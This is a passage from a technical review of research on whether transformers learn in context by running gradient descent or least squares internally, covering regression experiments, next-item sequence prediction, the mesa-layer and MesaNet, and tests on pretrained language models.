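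Hagiwara then trained networks of this shape ten times with different data and starting weights. In two of the ten runs, the layer normalization divisor had a correlation above 0.9 with V across 1,000 new prompts, as the construction predicts. Hagiwara analysed one of the two in detail. Its output agreed almost perfectly with the least-squares formula, but it divided the computation among positions differently than the construction does. Four steps of gradient descent with a carefully chosen learning rate reached about the same error, 0.000061 against 0.000058, but a two-layer network probably can't carry out four such steps.

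Two of the other eight runs had correlations below 0.5 and still made smaller errors than one of the two runs that fitted the construction. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), Hagiwara's earlier version of the study, likewise found strong signs of the mechanism in two runs out of ten, and the most accurate run was not one of them. Hagiwara concluded that networks of this size may have several kinds of solver for the same task. So the random starting weights may determine which algorithm a network runs, even when architecture, task and accuracy are nearly the same.

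The training conditions also favoured a closed-form solution. The training target was the least-squares answer itself, whereas most studies use the value at the test input, and an extra penalty pushed unneeded output weights towards zero. Hagiwara suggests changing both in future work. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves more generally that transformers can approximate least squares and ridge regression to any precision, but Hagiwara's ten runs show that such a proof is little help in predicting what training will find.

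### Failure on unfamiliar targets

The most direct evidence against transformers learning a general algorithm comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested them against the standards of numerical software. A least-squares routine should be accurate to the limits of the computer's arithmetic and work on any problem of the right form, whatever distribution it comes from.

The transformers met neither standard. On problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns, the deepest networks that Liu and colleagues could train stopped improving at a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸, roughly a million times larger than the error gradient descent can reach. By itself this is weak evidence that the networks don't run gradient descent, because an error of 10⁻⁸ is negligible for most purposes and a network could run gradient descent with some rounding error.

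The second test is stronger evidence that the transformer was not running gradient descent. Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems whose input matrices all had the same largest singular value and the same ratio between the largest and smallest, which together determine how fast gradient descent converges. They then changed only the scale of the targets. Gradient descent converges equally fast after this change, because its learning rate depends only on the inputs. Multiplying every target by ten multiplies its answers by ten and its squared errors by a hundred. The transformer's error rose by a factor of 10⁸.

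Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to softmax attention. Gradient descent consists largely of multiplications, and they proved that one softmax layer with a single head cannot exactly square its input, so it cannot exactly multiply two numbers. In a separate test, an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply numbers still had an error of about 10⁻⁶.

Architectures that consist only of sums and products did much better. Using a training procedure designed for high precision, Liu and colleagues trained three-layer models, one of them built on linear attention, to perform a single step of gradient descent almost as accurately as the hardware allows. One such model, applied repeatedly, had a generalization error on unfamiliar targets 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's. But it was trained on the results of gradient steps, and Liu and colleagues did not get a network to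 learn the algorithm from correct answers alone.

### Memorizing tasks or learning a method

A network that could run a general method may memorize the training tasks instead, because that may be easier. The one-layer networks of von Oswald and colleagues matched gradient descent only when the set of training tasks was large enough. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied these two outcomes in detail in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, using Markov chains instead of regression. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed set of K randomly drawn chains.

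The network has two good ways to predict the next state. It can work out which of the K chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities from its weights, or it can count how often each state has followed the current one in the sequence and predict from those counts. Recall needs less of the sequence to predict well but fails on chains that were not in the training set, while counting works on any chain.

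Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds for K. Below the first, the network memorizes the chains. Just above it, the network suddenly learns to count, but with further training it drifts back to memorizing. Above the second, it apparently keeps counting permanently. They explain the first threshold by how fast two circuits form. The counting circuit takes the same time to form whatever K is, so with enough chains it appears before the network has memorized them. The second threshold comes from limited capacity, because with too many chains the network can no longer reliably store and retrieve any of them.

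Both kinds of network improve as the sequence grows, so both learn in context, but only the counting network builds its answer from the sequence alone. Testing on new sequences from the training chains would not reveal this difference, because the memorizing network also does well on those. A network can also have a general method at one checkpoint and lose it later while its training loss keeps falling, so what someone finds by inspecting it during training may not hold later.

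The number of times a network reuses its weights can also matter. On very long prompts with fixed input variances, one linear layer can store step sizes that give the exact answer in a single step, but these are wrong once the variances change. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a layer when it must run several times before it answers. More repetitions push the solution towards ordinary gradient descent, which uses one step size for all directions and generalises better to new distributions. Error on the training distribution doesn't reveal this improvement, because it can be zero with or without the extra repetitions.

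Recent work has extended the gradient-descent account to classification, where the answer is a category. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, found that a trained softmax layer resembles one step of gradient descent that gives nearby examples the most weight and adapts its step size to the prompt. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, proved that softmax layers can perform gradient descent with each gradient rescaled, and that training can produce such a layer. In their proof the training signal is a gradient step, as it was for Liu and colleagues' most accurate models.

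### How far the inner loss predicts behaviour

If a network minimizes the squared error on its examples, we would expect it to keep finding good fits when the examples change. One test is to make every target ten times larger. Least squares, gradient descent and GD++ then give answers ten times larger, because the targets enter their formulas only through multiplication by the inputs. The 12-layer softmax transformer's answer does not scale this way.

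Larger inputs make plain gradient descent overshoot, as they did for the one-layer network, and GD++ does even worse. In the example with two directions, tripling the inputs raises the larger average square from 4 to 36. The GD++ transformation, which reduced 4 to 1.44, now increases 36 to 243. The second step, at a rate of 0.89, then multiplies the remaining error along that direction by more than 200.

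The linear networks fail on the larger inputs in the way their update rules predict, so for them the rule is a better guide than the loss, which would lead one to expect a good fit. For standard transformers with softmax attention, the loss predicts the answers well on prompts like those in training. On the rescaled targets its predictions were off by many orders of magnitude, and gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's method would not have predicted that failure either.

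## Networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence

In the regression experiments, the training loss directly rewarded learning from examples. The next-token loss used for language models does not, because it doesn't mark any part of the text as an example. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, researchers from Google and ETH Zürich trained small transformers on artificial sequences with this next-item loss and found that the networks still fitted a temporary model to each sequence as they processed it. If that is right, a learning procedure can develop inside a network as a by-product of training it to predict.

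### Sequences with a hidden rule

Each sequence came from a system with a state h, a list of numbers that changes at every step:

h_{t+1} = W·f(h_t) + noise, s_t = C·h_t + noise

The network sees only the observations s. In the simplest task, f leaves its input unchanged and the network observes the whole state, so each item is a fixed matrix W times the previous item, plus noise. In the partly observed task, the state has 15 entries and the network sees 5 numbers computed from them. In the nonlinear task, f is a small neural network. The training loss was the squared error in predicting the next observation, summed over a sequence of 50 items.

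W was always orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects the state without changing its length. Each sequence had a new random W, so a network couldn't store W in its weights and had to estimate it from the sequence. The training therefore did require in-context learning, though indirectly, through the data instead of the loss.

In a control experiment where every sequence shared a single W, a network with one linear attention layer did far better than one step of gradient descent. Its weights had no clear structure, and the tests described below found almost no sign of an inner optimizer. The networks had learned W and could predict well very early in the sequence. Next-item training produced a fitting procedure when the rule changed from one sequence to the next, but it does not do so by itself. The researchers varied the rule to imitate the variety of real text.

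### The inner objective

For the fully observed linear task, the hypothesis is that the network fits a matrix Φ that predicts each item from the one before. At position t it lowers the loss

L_t(Φ) = Σ_{t'=1}^{t−1} ½ ‖s_{t'+1} − Φ s_{t'}‖²

This is the squared error of the temporary model on the sequence so far. The prediction for the next item is then Φ s_t.

In the sequence 1, 2, 4, the hidden rule is doubling. Neighbouring items form the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the same examples as in the line-fitting problem, and the new input is 4. Least squares gives Φ = 2 and predicts 8. One gradient step from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1 gives Φ = 1 and predicts 4.

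The weights determine which vectors count as inputs and targets and how the layer combines them, and the activations hold the input-target pairs. No part of the network contains this loss as a formula, and no layer computes its value. As in the regression layer, the fitted model appears only through its effect, here the product Φ s_t. The loss differs at every position because each new item adds a pair, and the network works on the problems for all positions in parallel.

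A single linear layer uses the same step size at every position t in the sequence. The loss is a sum over pairs, so its slope grows with the number of pairs, and the best step for these sequences is roughly 1/(t − 1). A fixed step is therefore too small early on and too large later, and training produces a compromise.

### Binding, preconditioning and fitting

A layer can take the gradient step only if a single token holds both an input and its target. In the regression experiments, the researchers built the tokens that way. In sequence prediction, each token holds only the current observation, so the network has to form the pairs itself. The first attention layer does this by copying the previous item into the current position, an operation called token binding. The resulting pairs form a small training set.

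When the network receives only part of the state, it needs to bind more than just the previous item. Suppose a point moves around a circle by the same angle θ at every step and the network receives only its horizontal position. One observation doesn't determine which way the point is moving, but two do, since s_{t+1} = 2cos θ · s_t − s_{t−1}. In general, if the network joins enough neighbouring observations to have at least as many numbers as the hidden state, a linear rule maps each bundle to the next, ignoring noise. With 5 observed numbers and 15 hidden ones, that takes at least three observations. Least squares then works as before, with bundles in place of single items.

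A next-item predictor cannot run ordinary gradient descent by taking one step in each layer, because its tokens cannot use later items in the sequence. After the first layer, the token at an early position holds the prediction of a model fitted only to the data up to that position. A second step at position t would need the latest model's errors on all the old pairs, which are not available. The regression networks did not have this problem, because every example token could draw on all the examples. According to *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, stacking gradient steps in this way gives a biased procedure that should be slower than ordinary gradient descent.

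The alternative is to leave Φ alone for most of the layers and transform the current input instead. If S holds the past inputs as columns, the layers compute an approximation to

(S Sᵀ + (1/λ) I)⁻¹ s_t

where the term with λ is a ridge penalty. After this preconditioning, a single gradient step gives the exact regularized least-squares prediction.

In the sequence 1, 2, 4, the past inputs are 1 and 2, so S Sᵀ is 1² + 2² = 5. Without the penalty, the transformed input is 4/5 = 0.8. The fitting step multiplies this by the sum of targets times inputs, 2·1 + 4·2 = 10, to give 8.

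Attention can't divide by 5 directly, but it can approximate the division by repeating the rule z ← z + 0.1·(4 − 5z). Starting from 0, z becomes 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and the predictions are 4, 6, 7 and 7.5. Four steps of gradient descent on Φ give exactly the same predictions. The preconditioning layers thus match gradient descent, but they update the input instead of Φ, using only the past observations, which are the same at every layer. The researchers' construction also adds a momentum term, which makes the approximation converge faster.

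### What the trained networks did

The researchers first tested the fitting step alone by giving a single linear layer tokens that already combined each pair. The trained layer matched one gradient step almost exactly, as in the regression experiments. The match became perfect only when the gradient step started from a learned Φ instead of zero. The researchers traced some faint extra structure in the weights to a slightly modified inner objective.

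*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a certain condition on the data, training one linear layer to predict the next item leads it to perform a single gradient step on the least-squares loss. Without that condition, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) studies a related setting, where each example in the prompt is a whole trajectory of a Markov chain. It identifies a structural limit on what one linear layer can learn in this setting, and finds that the forward pass of a deeper linear network amounts to solving a problem with several objectives at once.

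A network with six linear layers is harder to interpret. Each attention head has 3,200 numbers in its two weight products, but after training most were near zero and the rest formed regular diagonal blocks. The researchers replaced each block with its average value, which reduced each head to 16 numbers. Averaging this compressed network with the trained one left the loss almost unchanged. So the network runs a simple procedure, but the 16 numbers are not enough to identify it, and the researchers could not match them exactly to their construction.

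They trained linear probes to recover either the next item or the preconditioned input. Both kinds of probe did better at deeper layers and with longer sequences. The improvement in recovering the next item is weak evidence, because any good predictor should get closer to the answer from layer to layer. The improvement in recovering the preconditioned input is more specific evidence, because that input does not appear in the training loss. Neither result shows that the network uses what the probe recovers.

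The standard transformers had seven layers with softmax attention, MLPs and layer normalization, and received ordinary single-item tokens.

| Part of the mechanism | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token binding | Recover earlier items from the first layer's output at position 50 | Item 49 almost perfectly when the state is fully observed, items 46 to 49 when it is partly observed |
| Token binding | Average the first layer's attention over 2,048 sequences | Attention goes to the current and previous positions whatever the data |
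| Nonlinear features | Recover the output of the hidden function f after the MLPs | Improves during training, especially in early layers |
| Preconditioning | Recover the preconditioned input at each layer | Improves with depth and sequence length |
| Fitting | Compare prediction errors with the constructed algorithm | Three layers match three steps, and seven layers match seven |

The researchers also tested whether softmax attention behaves like the linear attention that the theory assumes. One layer at a time, they replaced a softmax layer with a linear layer trained to imitate it. They varied the size of the observations from 4 to 60 numbers, with sequence length set to four times the observation size. For large observations, replacing any layer after the first made little difference. Replacing the first layer did matter, which makes sense because copying one particular position needs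 the sharp selection that softmax provides.

The comparison of errors is stronger evidence because the researchers tuned the constructed algorithm to predict as well as possible in the given number of steps, not to resemble the transformer. The error curves matched over the whole length of the sequence. They also matched on partly observed tasks once the algorithm received the right bundles of observations, and on nonlinear tasks once it received the true features.

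As with regression, though, a match in error does not identify the algorithm. The steps and layers don't correspond exactly either, since the first of the seven layers does the binding. I trust the claim about binding most, because the attention patterns show it directly. The claim that the later layers fit a linear model is well supported on these tasks, but exactly how they do so is less certain.

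### Retrieval and fitting

Earlier work on language models had explained in-context learning by a different mechanism, the induction head. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and predicts the token that followed it. It needs two layers. The first binds each token to the one before it, exactly as in the fitting account, and the second searches the bound tokens for a match. For sequences of vectors, the prediction is

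ŝ_{t+1} = Σ_{t'} s_{t'+1} · softmax(β s_{t'}·s_t)

The sum runs over the past items, and a large β puts nearly all the weight on the single best match.

The two accounts differ in what the second stage does with the pairs. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, an induction head can only return some average of the earlier successors, 2 and 4, so it never predicts 8. Least squares finds the doubling rule and applies it even when the input is unlike any earlier one.

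Retrieval gets worse as the observations get larger, because in many dimensions hardly any past item is close to the current one. The researchers compared retrieval with least squares, using the best settings for each and keeping the number of items per dimension constant. Retrieval's error grew with the dimension, while the error of least squares barely changed. Retrieval also depends on the sharpness of softmax, so the finding that the later layers behave almost linearly is evidence against retrieval on these tasks. It is weak evidence about text, where tokens are discrete and exact repetitions are common.

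D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied a next-token task with discrete tokens. To generate each token, the process picks one of the last m tokens at random and draws the new token from that token's row in a table of transition probabilities. The table is the same for all sequences, so a network can store it in its weights. The probabilities λ of picking each of the m positions are new for each sequence, so the network has to infer them.

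Plain gradient descent suits this problem poorly because a step can make a probability negative. Mirror descent instead multiplies each probability by the exponential of the step size times the slope, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The inner objective is the likelihood of the sequence so far. Starting from equal probabilities, one step divides the credit for each token among the earlier positions. Suppose the table gives C a probability of 0.6 after B and 0.2 after A, and the sequence runs A, B, C. Then B gets 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the credit for C, and A gets 25%. The step adds up the credit over the sequence and applies a softmax to the totals.

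D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed a three-layer transformer whose first layer computes the credits, whose second averages them, and whose third uses the resulting estimate of λ as its attention shares. Trained three-layer networks matched the construction in their predictions and attention patterns, and their first layer had learned the transition table. Five-layer networks did about as well as two steps of mirror descent, but D'Angelo and Flammarion present this only as a comparison of performance.

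They also found that on longer sequences, a few steps of mirror descent came much closer to the best possible prediction than running it until it converged. Minimizing the inner loss completely would have made the network a worse predictor, just as fitting noisy examples perfectly made predictions worse in regression.

### A regression test after training

The researchers then tested their trained sequence predictors on a task outside their training. They drew a new random W and unrelated inputs x, and presented the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, with each y equal to W x. With the networks' weights fixed, the error fell as the number of examples grew, so the procedure the networks had acquired for predicting sequences also worked, to a degree, for learning from examples.

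The error rose briefly before it fell. Other researchers had observed such an early rise, called early ascent, in language models. Here the cause is token binding, which joins *every* pair of neighbours. It joins x₁ to y₁ correctly, but also joins y₁ to x₂, as if x₂ were an answer. With n examples, there are n correct pairs and n − 1 spurious ones.

In one dimension with a slope of 2, the correct answer to the prompt 1, 2, 3 is 6. The correct pair (1, 2) alone would give that answer. With the spurious pair (2, 3) included, the least-squares slope is (2 + 6)/(1 + 4) = 1.6, and the prediction is 4.8. A wrong pair has a lot of influence when there are few pairs. As evidence for this explanation, the researchers ran ordinary least squares on the same overlapping pairs, and its error rose and fell in a similar way.

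Adding more examples does not entirely remove the damage from the spurious pairs. The test uses random inputs, so these pairs have no consistent relation and pull the fit towards zero. Because they make up about half of the data, the fitted matrix approaches W/2, and the squared error levels off at a quarter of the error from always answering 0.

The researchers trained a single separator token, without changing the network's weights, and placed it between the examples so that y₁ and x₂ were no longer adjacent. This reduced the error considerably. A trained prefix of 20 tokens reduced it further for the first few examples. The networks could also learn a second task when it followed the first in the same prompt.

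This failure is more like the red-door maze than the one-layer network's overshooting is. The fitting procedure works and fits its pairs well, but they are the wrong pairs for the task. The inner objective, predicting every item from its neighbour, came from the training data and did not change when the task did. The result was a poor estimate of a matrix, which a separator could largely correct.

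### Building the optimizer into the network

If transformers spend several layers approximating least squares, a layer that solves it exactly should do the same job in one. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* introduced such a layer, the mesa-layer. It uses the same keys, queries and values as ordinary attention, but computes

Φ̂_t = arg min_Φ ½ Σ_{t'≤t} ‖v_{t'} − Φ k_{t'}‖² + (1/2λ)‖Φ‖²

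and outputs Φ̂_t q_t. The keys are the inputs of a regression problem, the values are the targets, and the query is the new input. When a new item arrives, the layer updates the previous solution instead of starting again.

A network with one softmax layer for binding and one mesa-layer beat the seven-layer transformers on the synthetic tasks. The researchers took this as further support for their account, since standard transformers came closer to its performance as they got deeper. But the result mainly shows that least squares works very well on these data. In small language models trained on English text and code, replacing linear attention with mesa-layers also improved predictions, and two-layer models with mesa-layers roughly matched those with softmax attention. The researchers acknowledged that such results are not enough to show that standard transformers do the same thing internally.

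The first mesa-layer had to process a sequence one item at a time during training, which made it too slow for large models. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) solved this with the conjugate gradient method, a fast iterative way to solve linear equations. The method's main operation has the same form as linear attention. They also let the layer gradually forget old items, and trained models of up to a billion weights on 50 billion tokens of text.

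The mesa-layer was compared with recurrent networks, which keep a fixed-size summary of the past instead of looking back at every token. Many of these can also be described as fitting a linear model, but with only one gradient step on each new item. After the single pair (1, 2), a step of size 0.2 on half the squared error moves the slope from 0 to 0.4, while a mesa-layer with a negligible penalty moves it to about 2.

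Language models' predictions are usually measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Averaged over six text collections, the billion-weight MesaNet had a perplexity of 13.79, and the other recurrent models ranged from 13.87 to 14.58. An ordinary transformer scored about the same as MesaNet on average, but MesaNet predicted better in the first several hundred tokens and worse after that.

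| Test, billion-weight models | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs long context (% correct) | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Recalling information from the prompt (% correct) | 41.8 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples (% correct) | 10.1 | 7.0 |

The transformer's lead is largest in recall, because softmax attention can go back to the exact token, whereas a linear model has to compress everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. The transformer was also better at translation from examples. MesaNet's main drawback is the computation it needs, since each step of its solver takes about as much work as a whole layer of linear attention. It was trained with 30 steps, but stopping once the solution was accurate enough gave the same quality with an average of about 9.

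Engineers built an optimizer into MesaNet, so nobody needs probes to find out whether the network contains one. They chose the squared error, the penalty and the solver, and they can measure how close each solution is to the minimum or stop the solver early. Strictly speaking, this optimizer isn't a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because training did not produce it. Von Oswald and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers.

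Training determines the content of the regression problems by setting the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries. These matrices determine what each layer fits to what. In the synthetic experiments the targets were the next observations, but in a language model they are learned vectors with no obvious meaning, and every attention head in every layer has its own. The regression problems in some heads, but not others, needed more solver steps as the text got longer. The engineers know the exact form of every inner objective in the network, but they would still have to work out what any of them represents.

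## Whether pretrained language models learn this way

Hand-built weights prove that a transformer can carry out gradient descent. There is also evidence that small transformers learn to do so when trained on a suitable task, though it is strong for linear attention and weaker for standard transformers. Most readers have a third claim in mind, that when a model like GPT-3 reads a few-shot prompt, its layers fit a temporary model to the examples by gradient descent. This could be false even if the first two claims are true.

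In a comment on the forum post *Paper: transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, von Oswald limited the claim of understanding to attention-only transformers on the simple problems studied, and was still looking for a way to check the hypotheses in pretrained models.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, explain why extending the results from small networks to language models is a large step. Researchers trained the small regression networks on the same kind of task, in the same format, that they later used to test them, whereas language models train on ordinary text, which has no fixed format or family of tasks.

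They also compared the hand-built weights with real ones. At the vector size of LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMa's have far fewer. This is weak evidence, because rotating the coordinates in which a network stores its vectors fills the matrices with non-zero numbers without changing any output. Their observation about another language model, GPT-J, is more useful. Over a stretch of its training, its weights kept changing while its few-shot accuracy on news articles hardly changed. If GPT-J runs gradient descent, many different settings of its weights must do so.

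### Attention rewritten as a gradient update

The best-known argument that language models do learn this way comes from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, which first appeared in December 2022. It starts from a fact about a single linear layer, a matrix W that multiplies its input. Training on example i adds a product of two vectors to W. One is the input x_i, and the other is an error signal e_i, the slope of the loss at the layer's output times minus the step size. After several examples the layer computes

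(W + Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ) x = W x + Σ_i e_i (x_i·x)

The last sum is linear attention, with x as the query, the old inputs as keys and the error signals as values.

Dai and colleagues then ran the identity backwards. They dropped the softmax from an attention layer and split its sum into the tokens of the question and the tokens of the examples:

output = (Σ_question v_j k_jᵀ) q + (Σ_examples v_i k_iᵀ) q

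The matrix in the first bracket is there even without examples, and the one in the second bracket looks like an update to it. They call the values of the example tokens "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a particular task.)

However, this identity holds for every linear attention layer, including one with random weights. In the trained linear layer, e_i is an error, so it is zero when the layer already handles example i perfectly. In the attention layer, v_i is whatever vector the value matrix produces, and nothing in the derivation makes it shrink as the answers improve. The values in the one-layer regression network are errors on the examples only because training found weights that make them so.

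Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) make the same concession about a similar result in *Learning without training*. Any series of changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss. For example, if a number w moves from 3 to 5, that is one step of gradient descent on the loss −2w with a step size of 1. If w moves to −10 instead, the loss 13w fits. Since such a description fits any change, it is no evidence about what a model does. Evidence that language models learn this way has to come from experiments.

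### What the similarity scores measured

Dai and colleagues took two GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and six text-classification tasks, most of them about the sentiment of a sentence. For each task, they put up to 32 examples in the prompt of one copy of the model and fine-tuned another copy on the same examples. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt. They then listed the shared examples, order and focus on keys and values among the similarities between the two methods, but they had built those similarities into the experiment themselves.

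Fine-tuning and in-context learning differed widely in accuracy. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning, and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. Anyone who explains in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning has to explain why it works so much better than explicit fine-tuning.

One measure was the share of questions that fine-tuning corrected that the prompted model also got right. It averaged 86% and 89% for the two models. These figures are weak evidence of close agreement, because the prompted model got most questions right anyway. On SST-2, the smaller model with prompting correctly answered 91.8% of the corrected questions and 92.7% of all questions.

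Another measure compared the change that each method made to the attention layers' outputs. The cosine similarity averaged 0.19 (an angle of about 79 degrees) for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, whereas random changes scored about 0. For the one-layer regression network, the corresponding comparison of fitted models gave almost 1. It is also easy to score higher than random changes, because a random vector with thousands of entries is nearly perpendicular to almost any other vector. Two changes that both improve the answers may well have something in common without sharing a method.

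*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) identifies a flaw in the measure. Dai and colleagues rescaled each output vector to length one before subtracting the model's original output, so part of the original output stays in both differences and makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues showed that if the two changes are unrelated random noise, each with a squared length three times that of the original output, the measure gives 0.25, which is more than the real models scored. Without the rescaling, the average similarity in their own runs with the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

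They then ran the comparison on untrained transformers. These can't learn in context, so any similarity they show must come from the architecture or the method of measurement. For changes in attention outputs, the untrained and pretrained models both averaged 0.09 over the five tasks compared. For changes in attention weights, the pretrained model averaged 0.22 against 0.15 for the untrained ones, though it scored lower on two of the five tasks. So the most direct evidence from Dai and colleagues is no stronger than a proper baseline, and a small difference remains in attention weights, which are less informative about the final answer.

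### Why a forward pass can't copy fine-tuning

Deutch and colleagues also explain why a close match was unlikely. Fine-tuning computes the error at the end of the network and sends it backwards, so the update to layer 3 depends on what layers 4 to 24 did with its output. During a forward pass, layer 3 runs before those layers, so its response to the examples can only use what layers 1 and 2 have computed. The researchers call this constraint layer causality.

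Researchers have tested a version of gradient descent that updates each layer without using the layers after it. Each layer's output goes straight through the model's final readout, which turns it into a guess at the next token. The error of that guess then updates only that layer, one token at a time. A network could plausibly imitate this, because the intermediate layers of a language model often already give a reasonable guess.

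| Average similarity to in-context learning, six tasks | Ordinary fine-tuning | Layer-by-layer version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention outputs | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Changes in attention weights | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The layer-by-layer version did better on every task except news classification. The scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the improvement came from something incidental, such as this version's much larger updates. They call the results mixed, which seems right.

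Their paper also clears up a confusion about what gradient descent acts on. Dai and colleagues meant the transformer's own weights, whereas in the regression experiments it acts on a tiny temporary model with perhaps ten parameters. Deutch and colleagues call the first kind the strong correspondence, and their results count against it. A language model could fail all of these tests and still fit small models in its activations.

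### LLaMa-7B against its fine-tuned copies

Shen and colleagues looked at behaviour instead of internal similarity. If in-context learning is equivalent to some training algorithm, shuffling the examples should affect both in the same way. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. For example, to fit a slope to the conflicting examples (1, 2) and (1, 4), gradient descent might start from zero and use a step size of 0.5. One averaged step gives 1.5 in either order. Taking the examples one at a time gives 2.5 if (1, 4) comes last and 2 if (1, 2) does.

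Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders and found that its output probabilities varied far more than those of copies fine-tuned on the same articles. Deutch and colleagues reply that one can apply gradient descent to the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, which makes their order matter. That answers the theoretical argument, but it doesn't fully answer the measurement. Shen and colleagues also tried stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two common training algorithms that can depend on order, and the prompted model was still much more sensitive to order. This only rules out exact equivalence, because a model could run something close to gradient descent and also give extra weight to recent examples.

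The main experiment used four classification tasks and one to eight examples. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, since the earlier theory suggested that a temporary model might be located there. They compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on accuracy, the overlap between the ten most likely next tokens, and a version of that overlap that accounts for the probabilities. The two differed clearly on all three measures. Changing the order of the examples altered the results of in-context learning much less than switching to fine-tuning did.

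It is less clear what the low overlap means. Shen and colleagues also compared copies fine-tuned with different learning rates and amounts of training, and most of those pairs had little overlap either. Since runs of gradient descent often don't match each other on this test, it can't tell us much about whether in-context learning is gradient descent. They also trained for 200 passes over at most eight examples, while the regression networks took only a few steps.

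The accuracy results are harder to dismiss. In-context learning usually did better than fine-tuning and improved faster with more examples. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies between 36% and 49% on the four tasks. It took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, roughly the accuracy that in-context learning reached with far fewer. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may use the examples to recognize a task it has already learned. They also acknowledge that they could not search every subset of weights for a hidden temporary model.

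### Context as a change of weights

These experiments used models from early 2023 or before with up to 7 billion weights, which are small and old by now. The question is still open. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review from May 2026, describes the idea that each layer performs one gradient step as debated.

The most discussed recent theory comes from Dherin and colleagues, and it concerns the MLP that follows each attention layer. Suppose the MLP starts by multiplying its input by a matrix W. Without the examples, attention hands it a vector a, and with the examples it hands it a different vector a′. The output with the examples is the same as the output without them from an MLP whose matrix has changed by

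ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This works because ΔW·a equals W a′ − W a. For an example with single numbers, let W be 1.5, a be 2 and a′ be 6. The MLP's first step then gives W a′ = 9. The formula gives a ΔW of 3, so W + ΔW is 4.5, and multiplying that by a also gives 9.

The result is exact and covers softmax attention, which most earlier theory did not. Dherin and colleagues point out that the network never computes ΔW, and that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, even before training. So the result by itself has the same weakness as the earlier argument.

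A more specific reason to doubt that ΔW is a fitted model is that it depends on the question. If another question gives a = 1 and a′ = 2, then ΔW is 1.5, not 3. A slope fitted to examples would stay the same for every new input. Dherin and colleagues address this by computing one fixed update that works approximately for many questions. Its accuracy on new questions improved as they increased the number of questions used to compute it, up to 100.

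They also compared the implicit updates with real fine-tuning of the MLP weights. Both lowered the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions, which is better evidence than the identity. But the network had been trained on linear regression, so the result supports the claim about small networks and adds no evidence about language models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every position, later layers and layer normalization. It too tests the result only on regression, and suggests testing models trained on language next.

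### Probing newer language models

Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, designed a test that gives regression problems to a pretrained language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, an open model with 1.1 billion weights. They planned to compare its errors on random linear functions with those of one gradient step from zero and of GD++, and to add sine waves as an unfamiliar case. Their discussion of pretrained models covers only commercial ones on a classification task, so the test has no reported results yet. Similar errors would be weak evidence that the model uses either method, since quite different methods can make equally large errors.

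*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, October 2026) adds real gradient steps to a model while it reads. The models read books in pieces of 128 tokens. After predicting each piece, the model took one gradient step on its own error, changing some MLP weights in the last quarter of its layers. Saka restored the original weights before each new document. If a model's forward pass already did the equivalent of this step, the real step should add little.

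| Model | Type of attention | Reduction in loss on books |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | softmax | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | softmax | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | softmax | 5% |
| Nemotron-Diffusion-8B | softmax, diffusion model | 8% |
| DiffusionGemma-26B | softmax, diffusion model | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | hybrid | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | hybrid | 0.8% |

The diffusion models fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one, so their loss is a different quantity. The hybrids use a form of linear attention in three of every four layers. Each of those layers keeps a matrix S, and for every new token with key k and value v it makes the update

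S ← S − β (S k − v) kᵀ

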